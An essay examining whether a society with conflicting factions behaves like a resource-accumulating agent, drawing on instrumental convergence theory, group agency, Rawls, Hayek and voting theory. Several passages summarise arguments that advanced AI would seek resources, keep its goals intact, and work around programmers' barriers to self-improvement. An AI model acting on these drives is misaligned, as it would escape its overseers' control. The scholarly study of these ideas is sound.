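# Can a society with conflicting goals be modelled as an agent that accumulates resources?

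## The question and the ideas it rests on

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same means. Money, energy, land and technology help with most projects, so an agent with almost any project has a reason to get more of them. Computer scientists and philosophers developed the thesis for single agents, mostly imagined artificial ones, each with a consistent set of goals. The members of a human society, by contrast, want incompatible outcomes, and their elections, markets, ministries, armies and customs determine what the society does as a whole. Many societies have nevertheless grown richer and more powerful over long periods, and one could explain this growth in the same way, by saying that a society gathers resources because they are useful for every purpose. It is an open question whether that explanation also holds for a society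 with conflicting goals.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal, as a cook wants a sharp knife. *Resources* are means that can serve many goals: wealth, energy, land, labour, technology and organised power. A *faction* is a set of members who share final goals that other members do not. Two factions' final goals may be merely different, so that neither cares whether the other reaches its own. For example, one may want observatories and the other opera houses, though both want the same budget. Their goals may also be opposed, so that one faction's success is a loss to the other, as when one wants the border open and the other wants it shut.

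### The convergence thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including a drive to acquire resources. His standard example, which he develops in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it forms subgoals of getting more of both. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing banks. The robot also has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep them from rivals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a published lecture, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter.

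The example rests on a theorem from economics. An agent whose choices do not fit the maximisation of expected utility can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Omohundro illustrates the theorem with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He mentions collective agents only briefly, remarking that a conflict between "local rationalities" often underlies "global irrationality". A society with factions may therefore waste resources in a similar way, even if each faction reasons well about how to achieve its own goals.

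The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and stated it more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These instrumental goals include acquiring resources, surviving, keeping one's final goals intact, and improving one's cognition and technology. An agent has to recognise that such goals would help it, so the prediction is more reliable for agents that are better at means-end reasoning.

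Technology is central to the argument about resources. A resource's value depends on what its owner can make from it, and an agent with mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computation, backups, defences and more living beings. The same technology makes resources easy to get. Once an agent can build a self-replicating spacecraft, it needs only one successful launch because the copies can carry on the expansion, so even a small benefit would justify continuing. Bostrom concludes that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would harvest the cosmos beyond, because it could use the extra resources to compute better ways of running the planet and to fortify it.

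Impatience would not stop such an agent either. Bostrom makes the point in words, but symbols make it easier to check. Suppose the agent values one unit of benefit a period from now at $\delta$ units today, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A probe that costs $C$ to launch in period $t$, and brings in resources worth $B$ after $k$ further periods, has a present value of

$$\delta^t(\delta^k B - C).$$

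As $t$ grows, the expression shrinks towards zero, but its sign never changes, so if a launch is worthwhile today, a launch in a hundred million years is worthwhile too, provided costs and yields stay about the same.

Bostrom makes an exception for agents that lack easy ways to acquire resources or to convert raw matter and energy into something useful, because expansion may often use more resources than it returns. The same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. If rivals have already secured everything within reach, a latecomer has nothing left to colonise. Bostrom also grants that strategy among powerful agents complicates the picture in ways nobody yet fully understands. Both exceptions apply to ordinary human politics. No state has easy access to resources beyond the Earth, and a faction inside a state nearly always faces other factions that can tax it, outvote it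 or fight it. His conclusion about unlimited accumulation concerns an agent without serious rivals, which he calls a singleton.

Some of his remarks about people matter here as much as the argument about machines. He points out that an improvement in technology has to be an improvement for someone. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who expected to lose their livelihoods may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the looms. He also observes that people accumulate wealth far beyond their biological needs, much of it for status, mates, friends and influence. Status is largely a matter of rank, so people can compete to accumulate wealth for status without raising the average rank.

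Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom kept the idea but dropped the word, because "drive" suggests a psychological urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Most people in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, since failing to file causes trouble that interferes with much else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. The objection to the word is stronger for societies than for people, because a treasury has no urges. Any evidence that a treasury has instrumental goals must come from how it chooses among means.

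### Which society, and what kind of agent?

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to attribute goals to a thing without first looking inside it, called the intentional stance. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Any system whose behaviour this procedure predicts well is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", as Dennett wrote in his *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). The procedure works on people, clams and chess computers, and to a small extent on thermostats.

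Describing a system as an agent has to add something to what we already know about its behaviour. A lecturer could describe his lectern as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone knew that already, and the lecturer picked the desire to fit. A system is an *as-if agent* if treating it as pursuing goals meets this requirement and predicts its behaviour well, whatever happens inside it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply a similar standard to organisations and governments, and add that whether a system meets it can depend on the context. It is useful to describe a working robot as an agent, and much less useful once the robot is scrap.

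A *group agent* is an organised group that itself forms beliefs and goals and acts on them fairly consistently. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts firms, courts, universities and states as group agents because social scientists cannot make sense of what they do without ascribing goals to them. A group can be an agent even if its members have deep and lasting quarrels. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, and neither are workers on strike, who act together but each decide for themselves.

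"Society" can mean several things, some of which meet these standards better than others. A state is the best candidate, and Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, agrees with List that states are group agents. A market is a poor candidate. Stephanie Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, treats the participants in a market as a group of agents that is not itself an agent, because they are not committed to arriving at one consistent set of beliefs and preferences. Together they can still standardise the price of milk. She puts humanity in the same class, though it can make the Earth uninhabitable. A nation, meaning a whole population with its households, firms, churches and parties, contains group agents, including its state, but is not obviously one itself. Its wealth could grow by the same amount whether its government planned the growth or millions of separate savers produced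 it.

### Three claims

To say that a society accumulates resources as an agent would is to make three claims at once:

- *Agency:* the society behaves like one agent.
- *Growth:* it steadily gains resources.
- *Purpose:* it gains them because they serve its goals.

Purpose requires both agency and growth, because it means gathering resources to serve the society's own goals. Agency can exist without growth, since a club that spends each year's dues on a summer party may be a group agent even though it never accumulates resources. Growth can also occur without agency or purpose, and the clearest case comes from botany.

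In *The Solar Economy*, the biologist Richard Dawkins asks why a tree that stands alone in an open field is so tall. Its leaves would catch just as much light if the crown lay spread on the ground, and the tree would need far less wood. It is tall because its natural habitat is a forest, where a tree that overtops its neighbours takes their light. Dawkins imagines a forest in which all the trees somehow keep to ten feet. A mutant that grows to eleven feet gains more from the extra light than it uses to grow the extra trunk, so its descendants spread. Once every tree is eleven feet tall, each has to grow the additional foot of trunk but none gets any additional light, and a mutant at twelve feet now has the advantage. The trees stop getting taller at the height where growing one more foot would take more of the individual tree's resources than the extra light would provide.

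In a simplified version of the argument, a tree of height $h$ among neighbours of height $H$ catches light worth $L(h-H)$ and uses resources worth $C(h)$ to grow its trunk. The tree benefits from growing taller as long as the extra light is worth more than the extra wood. When all the trees are equally tall, growth therefore stops at the height where the gain from being slightly taller than the neighbours equals the extra resources needed, $L'(0)=C'(h)$. Each tree then nets $L(0)-C(h)$, which is lower at a hundred feet than at ten because the tree gets the same light but uses more resources on its trunk. Iwasa, Cohen and Leon (1985), in *Tree height and crown shape, as results of competitive games*, analysed a fuller game in which each tree maximises its net productivity in the light that its neighbours leave it. In their model, the common height rises with the density of the trees and the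 amount of leaf on each, and falls as height requires more resources.

Plants also compete below ground. *Competitive games among plants*, an ecology page from the University of Texas at Austin, describes an experiment that Gersani and colleagues published in 2001. They grew soybeans in separate or shared pots, with the same resources per plant. The plants that shared a pot put more into fine roots and less into seeds. The page also describes a model of height in which taller and taller invaders take over a community until the plants put everything into stems and no longer reproduce. The escalation stops at a viable height if a taller plant partly shades itself and so gains less from its extra height.

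Over the generations, the forest accumulates wood, which is stored energy and building material, so the growth claim is true of it until the trees reach their limit. The agency claim fails on Dennett's test. Anyone who treated the forest as a rational agent that wants light would wrongly predict a canopy near the ground. Giving the forest a desire to be tall would save the prediction only in the way that the lectern's desire to stay put does. The forest also shows no purpose, since the trunks do nothing for it as a whole. A single tree makes a much better as-if agent, because its height makes sense if we treat it as though it wanted light and weighed it against the resources needed to grow taller.

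Unlike trees, people have foresight and can agree on a limit. Dawkins doubts that this always helps much. At a racecourse, everyone would be more comfortable sitting, but one short spectator stands up to see better, the person behind has to stand too, and soon everyone is standing. Whether a society escapes this kind of competition depends partly on whether it contains something, such as a state, that can enforce a limit.

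### Two signs of instrumental pursuit

Because growth can come about in this way, evidence for purpose has to come from elsewhere. One sign is that the system finds another route when something blocks the first. In his lecture, Omohundro expected that if programmers put barriers round an intelligent system's code to stop it from improving itself, and improvement would serve its goals, it would treat the barriers as problems to solve, perhaps by building a proxy to run the computations it could not run itself. Pettit requires a related ability of all agents, which he calls purposive flexibility. A sunflower turns reliably towards the sun but is not an agent, because it copes with little except changes in the sun's angle. A simple robot that sets fallen bottles upright does qualify, because it adjusts to their size, shape and distance. A fuel embargo would be a fair test of a state. A government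 that wants fuel as a means should turn to new suppliers, rationing or substitutes, depending on which best keeps its plans going.

This is weak evidence on its own. When an embargo raises the price of a good, buyers and sellers find substitutes, although nobody plans for the market as a whole. Collins gives a grimmer example. If one person could no longer afford to fly and another became able to cut down trees, humanity would still be able to make the planet uninhabitable. It would keep that ability after losing any one way of doing so, even if nobody wanted the result.

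The other sign is that the agent stops gathering, because an agent that wants something only as a means has no reason to gather more once more would no longer help. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it now needs less. He also writes that even an unrivalled power might leave a technology undeveloped because it foresees no use for it, finds the cost too high or holds a final value that rules it out. A world government unsure of its own stability might not want to create tools that would help rebels.

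The stopping point matters. Trees also stop growing, but at a height that suits the individual tree, far above the height that would suit the forest. Failing to stop, however, doesn't prove much. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check the count, as long as each check made it slightly more confident and didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

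Real societies do give up money, labour and consumption to accumulate resources, so the informative cases are those where a resource is no longer useful but still takes money or labour to maintain. Suppose a state's only enemy disappears. If the government runs down its army, that is some evidence that it kept the army as a means to an end. If the army keeps growing because officers, suppliers and garrison towns each gain from it, their goals explain the growth rather than the state's, and the state is in the same position as the forest.

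## Why people with different ends may want the same means

The members of a society could decide together to accumulate resources even if they agreed about nothing else, as long as each saw that a larger stock would help with their own plans. Political thinkers worked out versions of this idea long before Bostrom applied it to machines. Together, these versions make the best case for thinking that disagreement about ends does not matter.

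### Agreement without shared ends

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, needed a way to compare how well off people are under different institutions. A utilitarian compares their satisfaction, which requires a common scale for different people's happiness. Rawls thought people could not agree on such a scale, still less on the worth of one another's plans, so he compared their means of carrying out those plans. He called these means *primary goods*, and supposed that a rational person wants them "whatever else he wants" and would rather have more of them than less. The main ones that depend on social institutions are rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

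Rawls's argument is close to Bostrom's thesis. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* treats both as uses of the idea that we can work out some of what agents have reason to do while knowing very little about their goals. Rawls used this idea optimistically, to find terms on which people with different plans could cooperate, while Bostrom used it to argue that a powerful machine might take everything within reach.

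Besides the means that each member of a society wants a share of, Rawls names some that the whole society has reason to want. Public order, public health and defence in a just war help all citizens to pursue their aims, and he thinks a society can judge policies on such matters by how well they serve this common interest. But he would not approve of every increase in a society's total wealth, because under his principles some people may have more income and wealth only if this improves the situation of those who have less.

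The economist Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that a household or a farm is an economy in the strict sense, because it divides its means among its ends according to one plan and one ranking. A country's market has no such ranking, so he called it a *catallaxy*, from a Greek verb that meant both to exchange and to change from enemy into friend. He thought barter was the decisive step towards large peaceful societies, which he described as "merely means-connected and not ends-connected". Two people who trade need rules about who owns what and how property changes hands, but they need not agree on what the goods are for, and they are more likely to gain from trading if their needs differ.

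In Hayek's account, people with different ends coordinate mainly through prices. If aluminium becomes cheap relative to magnesium, a manufacturer who can use either switches to aluminium. That leaves more magnesium for people who cannot easily do without it, though the manufacturer knows nothing about them or their purposes. Many adjustments of this kind increase the flow of goods, so Hayek calls the market a wealth-creating game, but he denies that the market as a whole pursues anything. In his view, its members' chief common purpose is to maintain an order that improves everyone's chances of reaching their own ends.

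Hayek makes three admissions that matter for a divided society. The first is that without an agreed ranking of needs, nobody can say which of two efficient combinations of goods is larger. If a country could build either more hospitals or more cathedrals, its citizens might disagree about which would make it richer.

He also admits that some people lose when others find better opportunities, and that the losers, like the handloom weavers, have an interest in preventing the change. He argues that such changes are likely to improve everyone's chances in the long run, provided governments do not protect each group that loses, but the improvement may come too late to help the losers.

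Hayek's third admission is that in a market we sometimes help to achieve ends "of which we would disapprove if we knew about them". He counts it as a strength that people can help one another without sharing or even knowing one another's aims. But this help depends largely on ignorance. A pacifist may be content to sell steel to a wholesaler but refuse to sell it to an arms factory. Political factions, however, usually know what their rivals want money for, because the rivals campaign on it.

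People can also cooperate when they know that their aims differ. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (Lindblom, 1959) describes an official who has to make policy on inflation. In principle, the official could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then calculate which of all possible policies would serve them best. This would require an enormous inquiry into what citizens value. Alternatively, the official could aim to keep prices level, bear a few other goals in mind and compare a handful of policies. Officials who use this second method choose their goals and policies together, according to a summary by Lindblom quoted in the University of Utah course notes *"Muddling Through"?*.

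Officials who work like this have no agreed objective to test a policy against, so Lindblom's test is whether people with different objectives agree on the policy itself. His best example is old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals in Congress favoured extending it because they wanted a stronger federal welfare system, while conservatives favoured it because they hoped unions would then demand less in private pensions. According to *Incrementalism Dead Yet Flourishing* (Bendor, 2015), the evidence that conflicting preferences shape policy has grown stronger since 1959, though Lindblom's recommended method has a more mixed record.

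Lindblom shows that factions can agree on means, but his argument doesn't imply that they will agree to accumulate resources. Two parties could just as well agree on a tax cut that leaves the treasury with less money, one because it wants a smaller state and the other because it wants to help poor families.

### Ways of life that wealth does not help

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are not equally useful for every idea of a good life. Money and personal liberty suit people with individual projects, but they are less useful to someone who believes that people can live well only in a certain kind of society, such as one whose members work together to develop the higher human capacities. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods* (1973), imagined a socialist who does not prefer more wealth to less, because he thinks that a good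 life consists in fulfilling work and that more than modest wealth would get in the way of it.

In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls replied that wealth need not serve private consumption, since churches and other associations need it too. He also argued that just institutions give every permissible way of life a fair chance to win followers, but need not guarantee that each one survives. In *A Theory of Justice*, he assumes that people can adjust their conceptions of the good to their situation. According to the foreword to a reprint of the book's first edition (1971), he later revised, among other things, his account of the nature and justification of primary goods in response to critics. In the later version, as Sharadin describes it, primary goods are what reasonable and rational people would want when they exercise their capacity to form, revise and pursue goals.

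This reply may be a good defence of a theory of justice, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting what societies do. A claim about what citizens need to form and pursue goals can be true even if many actual citizens would rather not have more of those things. The reply also works better for a person's own share than for the wealth of the society. A socialist of Schwartz's kind can give money away, and a village that rejects cars can refuse to buy any, but neither can avoid living in a country where everybody else is getting richer, and the village will still have its neighbours' traffic on the road.

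### What the formal results establish for one agent

A separate body of work concerns what a rational agent, rather than a person, would probably do if we knew almost nothing about its goals. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early model, in which an agent acts in a universe made up of separate regions and cares about the state of only some of them. Resources from any region let the agent do more elsewhere, and having them never harms it. It therefore tends to strip a region it doesn't care about whenever doing so yields more resources than it uses, just as solar panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. It trades with other agents only while trade brings in more than force would.

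Later work makes weaker assumptions about the agent's goals and reaches more cautious conclusions. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a resource may be useful to *have* without being rational to *pursue*. A billion dollars would help him with many projects, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Predicting whether people will pursue a resource therefore also requires knowing what they would have to give up, the risks and their alternatives.

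Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires. We expect her to like every possible world equally, she is as likely to like a world more than we expect as to like it less by the same amount, and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about the others. If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one of the acts would make her rich. With more options, or with further choices to come, three biases appear:

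- *Leaving less to chance.* Suppose Sia's desires for the different worlds follow the same bell curve. The spread in how much she might value an act is then proportional to $\sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$, where $P(W)$ is the probability that the act leads to world $W$. For an act with a certain result this is 1, and for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability it is 0.5. The certain act is more likely to be the best of several options, and also more likely to be the worst.
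- *Keeping her desires.* If Sia keeps her present desires, she can later pick whichever of two prizes she prefers. If she changes them, her new self will certainly pick the first prize. The better of two unknown outcomes is likely to beat a third, so she will probably keep her desires.
- *Having more choices later.* Suppose five prizes come up one per day and Sia may take only one. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she lets the first one go by with probability four-fifths.

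Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, technology or intelligence, or even towards survival. Having more choices later is different from having more power. If Sia gets another decision each time she survives a round of Russian roulette, and none if she plays safe, the bias towards later choices favours playing roulette.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the convergence thesis. His agent maximises expected utility, is certain that its utilities will stay the same, and faces a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals with three conditions: no outcome is more likely than another to be a favourite, no pattern of preferences has zero probability from the start, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. He counts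 an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over the outcomes.

How strongly the agent tends to choose power depends on what "wider" means. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power come close to this second case, since they may raise the chance of success at whatever an agent attempts, but he grants that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". His results are weaker when neither range contains the other but one would if we relabelled the outcomes.

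Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first position, because it can be sure of avoiding the bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is choosing, we can't rank the two positions by power in a way that predicts the choice.

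The two philosophers disagree about resources partly because their agents can care about different things. Sia can have desires about acquiring resources as well as about the results, and she is as likely to dislike acquiring them as to like it. Tarsney's agent cares only about final outcomes. His assumption fits money quite well, since most people want it for what it buys. It fits less well when people object to the means of growth, such as when a company wants to mine a mountain they hold sacred.

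Neither result carries over directly from one agent to a society. An agent gains from a wider range of options because it can ignore any option it dislikes. If $A$ is the smaller set of lotteries and $B$ the larger set that contains it, then for any utility function $u$

$$\max_{l\in B}u(l)\;\ge\;\max_{l\in A}u(l).$$

A faction cannot simply choose the option it likes best from everything its society could do, because the society's choice also depends on the other factions. Suppose a town council can afford only to repair a bridge, which everybody wants. With twice the budget, it would repair the bridge and also build a casino, which one faction detests. The larger budget allows everything the smaller one does, but the faction may still prefer the smaller one because it cannot stop the majority from building the casino.

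### More for each faction, or more for society

At the end of his paper, Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any combination of toppings just by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. But when people want different things and will not defer, he thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous, because I can get the outcome I want only if you are unable to prevent it.

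Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Almost any agent would have a reason to press it. If two factions with opposed goals find the button, each has a reason to press it and to keep the other away. So even if every faction wants more resources for itself, they may not all want society to have more.

A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be. It is an original illustration and does not come from any of the works above. Suppose a society gains one unit of resources. A faction controls a share $s$ of it and spends that share on its own goals, and other factions spend the rest. Let $h$ be the harm that the faction suffers from each unit the others spend, where a unit of its own spending is worth 1 to it. The faction's net gain is

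$$s-(1-s)h,$$

which is positive only if

$$s>\frac{h}{1+h}.$$

Let $h$ be the harm a faction suffers when its rival spends one unit of resources, divided by the benefit it gets from spending one unit itself. If the factions' ends are merely different, as with observatories and opera houses, $h$ is zero and a faction gains from growth if it controls any share of the new resources. If their ends are opposed, $h$ is positive. Suppose one faction pays for border guards and the other for guides who lead people past them, and each guide cancels the work of one guard at the same price. Then $h$ is 1, and a faction gains from growth only if it controls more than half of the new resources. If it costs less to destroy something than to build it, $h$ can be greater than 1.

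With $n$ factions of equal size, each controls $1/n$ of the new unit, and the condition becomes $h<1/(n-1)$. The harm that a faction can tolerate falls quickly as the number of factions rises:

| Number of equal factions | Share each controls | Harm at which growth stops being welcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 11 | 9% | 0.1 |

A society with many small factions can oppose growth even if no faction strongly dislikes the others. Each faction gets only a small share of the new resources and is harmed a little by how each of the others uses its share.

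The limit of $1/(n-1)$ also describes people who care only about rank. If a faction values only its lead over the average of the other factions, each unit that the others receive reduces that lead by exactly $1/(n-1)$. Each faction is then indifferent to growth that all share equally, but would still want a unit that went to it alone.

Dividing new resources unequally can satisfy every faction when some mind their rivals' gains more than others do. A division that every faction welcomes exists as long as their minimum shares, $h/(1+h)$ for each faction, add up to less than one. Suppose one of two factions has an $h$ of 2 and the other an $h$ of 0.25. The first needs more than two-thirds and the second more than 20%, so a split of 72 to 28 would satisfy both. If both had an $h$ of 2, no split would work, because each would need more than two-thirds.

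The same quantities give the value of taking resources from rivals. A faction that seizes one unit gains the unit and avoids the harm it would have done in rival hands, so it gains $1+h$ before subtracting the resources used in the seizure. With five equal factions and an $h$ of 0.25, growth of one unit is worth nothing to a faction, while seizing one unit is worth 1.25. As ends become more opposed, growth becomes less attractive and seizure more so. A faction would also give up as much as $h$ to destroy a unit it could not take. Each faction is treating resources as a means to its ends, but the society may end up with fewer of them.

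In practice, both $s$ and $h$ depend on institutions and on what people buy. A party that expects to lose office expects to control a smaller share of later spending, so it may leave its successor little to spend. Harm can also be negative, because people often gain from what their rivals pay for. A vaccination programme protects those who voted against it, and an army defends every faction in the country. Rawls's examples of the common interest are goods of this kind, and a faction that controls almost none of the budget can still want more of these goods. Hayek's case for growth is strongest for extra income in an ordinary market, because most of what people do with it does their political opponents little harm. His case is weakest for resources that a government can turn against some of its own citizens, such as police and prisons.

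Even a faction that welcomes growth may not be willing to contribute to it. This is Gallow's distinction between having and pursuing, applied to a group. If a faction must give up $c$ in effort or consumption to provide one more unit for society, it has reason to do so alone only if $s-(1-s)h>c$. If five equal factions have merely different ends, each would give up at most 0.2 for a unit that is worth 1 to all five together, though each would be pleased if the others provided it. If producing a unit requires giving up 0.5, no faction will produce it alone, although all would gain by sharing the contribution equally.

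## What majority voting does to conflicting goals

A vote could solve the problem of the five factions, because a majority can make everyone contribute to something that everyone wants. But members of a society also vote on how to use its resources, which they disagree about. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure, such as majority voting, that turns members' preferences into one collective preference. If some such rule always produced a consistent ranking of outcomes, a society could have goals in much the same way as a person, and we could sensibly ask which means serve them.

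### A budget that shrinks by majority vote

Suppose that three factions of equal size share a budget of 100 units and spend all of it on one thing. They rank the possible uses as follows:

- *Roads faction:* roads, schools, hospitals.
- *Schools faction:* schools, hospitals, roads.
- *Hospitals faction:* hospitals, roads, schools.

For any given use, every faction prefers a larger budget to a smaller one, but the use matters to them too. Each would give up 20 units to have its favourite use instead of its least favourite, and 10 units to have its second choice instead of its least favourite. Adding these amounts to the size of the budget gives the value of each proposal to each faction:

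| Proposal | Roads faction | Schools faction | Hospitals faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on roads | 120 | 100 | 110 |
| 99 on hospitals | 99 | 109 | 119 |
| 98 on schools | 108 | 118 | 98 |
| 97 on roads | 117 | 97 | 107 |

The society starts by spending 100 on roads. Someone proposes spending 99 on hospitals instead, and the Schools and Hospitals factions vote for it, since each gains 9. The Roads and Schools factions then vote to spend 98 on schools, and the Roads and Hospitals factions vote to spend 97 on roads. After three votes the money is going to roads again, but there is 97 of it instead of 100. Each faction has gained 9 twice and lost 21 once, so all three are 3 worse off.

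The amounts are an original illustration, but the rankings follow a pattern that the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. Two of the three factions prefer roads to schools, two prefer schools to hospitals, and two prefer hospitals to roads, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Omohundro's traveller wasted energy because the traveller's own preferences formed such a cycle, whereas here each faction's preferences are consistent and all three agree that more is better.

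Larger losses would not stop the majorities either. If every change used up nine units, each vote would still leave two factions better off by 1, and eleven votes would bring the budget down from 100 to 1. (This assumes that the factions care as much about the use of a small budget as about the use of a large one, which is unlikely near the end.)

Foresight might stop them. The Hospitals faction gains 9 from the first vote, but if it expects the second vote to follow, it is choosing between 100 on roads, which it values at 110, and 98 on schools, which it values at 98. It would then do better to vote against the change. A faction that expects to keep its gain for several years may still vote for the change.

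### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps majority voting is simply a bad rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better, and listed some conditions that a reasonable one should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works whatever rankings the members happen to have.
- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
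- *Weak Pareto:* if every member prefers one alternative to another, so does the society.
- *Nondictatorship:* there is no member whose preferences the society always adopts, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* how the society ranks two alternatives depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that with more than two alternatives, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every one except social ordering.

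Other voting rules have different drawbacks. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it. The four proposals in the table get 6 points for 100 on roads, 5 for 99 on hospitals, 4 for 98 on schools and 3 for 97 on roads. The society therefore has a consistent ranking, and it prefers more money to less. But if the ballot lists only the first two proposals, 99 on hospitals wins by two votes to one. The Borda count breaks the independence condition, so whoever chooses the proposals on the ballot can influence which one wins. Voters can also manipulate the result by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

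Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, so it does not prove that any particular society lacks a consistent collective ranking. If two of the three factions had the same ranking, majority voting would reproduce it. Whether majority voting gives a society consistent preferences therefore depends on what its members want.

One could also require less than a full ranking, and ask only that if the society strictly prefers A to B and B to C, it also strictly prefers A to C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that, with Arrow's other conditions in place, this leaves only rules under which some group decides whatever its members agree on and each member has a veto. If all three factions have vetoes, they will never vote the budget down from 100 to 97, because every step makes one of them worse off. But they will also miss opportunities to increase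 it. If the society is spending 100 on roads, which is worth 120 to the Roads faction, that faction would veto a plan to spend 115 on hospitals instead, which is worth only 115 to it.

### Voting on several issues at once

Most political decisions involve more than three options, because a government can set taxes, police numbers or school spending at any level. To model such decisions, the political scientist Richard McKelvey treated each policy as a point on a map with one dimension for each issue in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). He assumed that every voter has a favourite point and prefers policies closer to it. He proved that, except in rare cases, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

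Three voters whose favourite policies form a triangle are enough to show how this happens. Reflecting the current policy across the side that joins two voters' favourites gives a point exactly as far from both favourites as the current policy is. A point just short of that reflection is closer to both, so it wins by two votes to one. The next vote does the same with the next side, and so on around the triangle. If the triangle is equilateral and the policy starts at its centre, six votes can move it about three side-lengths away. Every voter is then more than four times as far from their favourite policy as at the start.

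The rare exceptions require an exact balance of voters on opposite sides of a policy. In *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980) showed that when an electorate is so large that voters spread continuously across the map, a policy is safe from every majority only if, for any range of directions, as many voters want to move it that way as want to move it the opposite way.

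In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979), the result no longer depends on distances. It holds for almost any continuous preferences, as long as no two voters want exactly the same thing, and the votes can lead even to outcomes that everyone likes less than the starting point. Dividing a budget is a simple case. Suppose the three factions can now split the 100 units, and each cares only about the amount that goes to its own favourite use:

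| Stage | Roads | Schools | Hospitals | Total | Factions in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34 | 33 | 33 | 100 | |
| First vote | 0 | 49 | 49 | 98 | Schools, Hospitals |
| Second vote | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 | Roads, Schools |
| Third vote | 21 | 0 | 1 | 22 | Roads, Hospitals |

Three votes have used up 78 units, and every faction has less than it started with. But if someone now proposed going back to the original split, all three would vote for it. Majority voting does not by itself tend to build up resources or run them down. The result depends on who makes the proposals, and someone who could keep the missing 78 units would have a reason to propose these three votes.

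In practice the person setting the agenda has less freedom than this suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller measured that freedom with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters in half. A smaller yolk makes it harder to steer votes far from the centre. Moving policy towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, so they expect realistic agendas to end up near there. Their argument applies to policies that can be placed as points on a map, where voters can share a centre. Factions that each want the whole budget for themselves have much less to agree on.

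### "They" or "it"

The economist James Buchanan argued in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954) that Arrow was looking for a rationality that no society could have. Only individuals have values, he thought, so only individuals can be rational or irrational in pursuing them, and calling a society irrational because its votes go in circles treats it as a person. Buchanan also saw an advantage in cycles, because people who lose one vote can hope to win the next, and no majority can impose its choice permanently. He kept to his individualist view in *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a later chapter written with Gordon Tullock, which starts from the presumption that "only the individual chooses".

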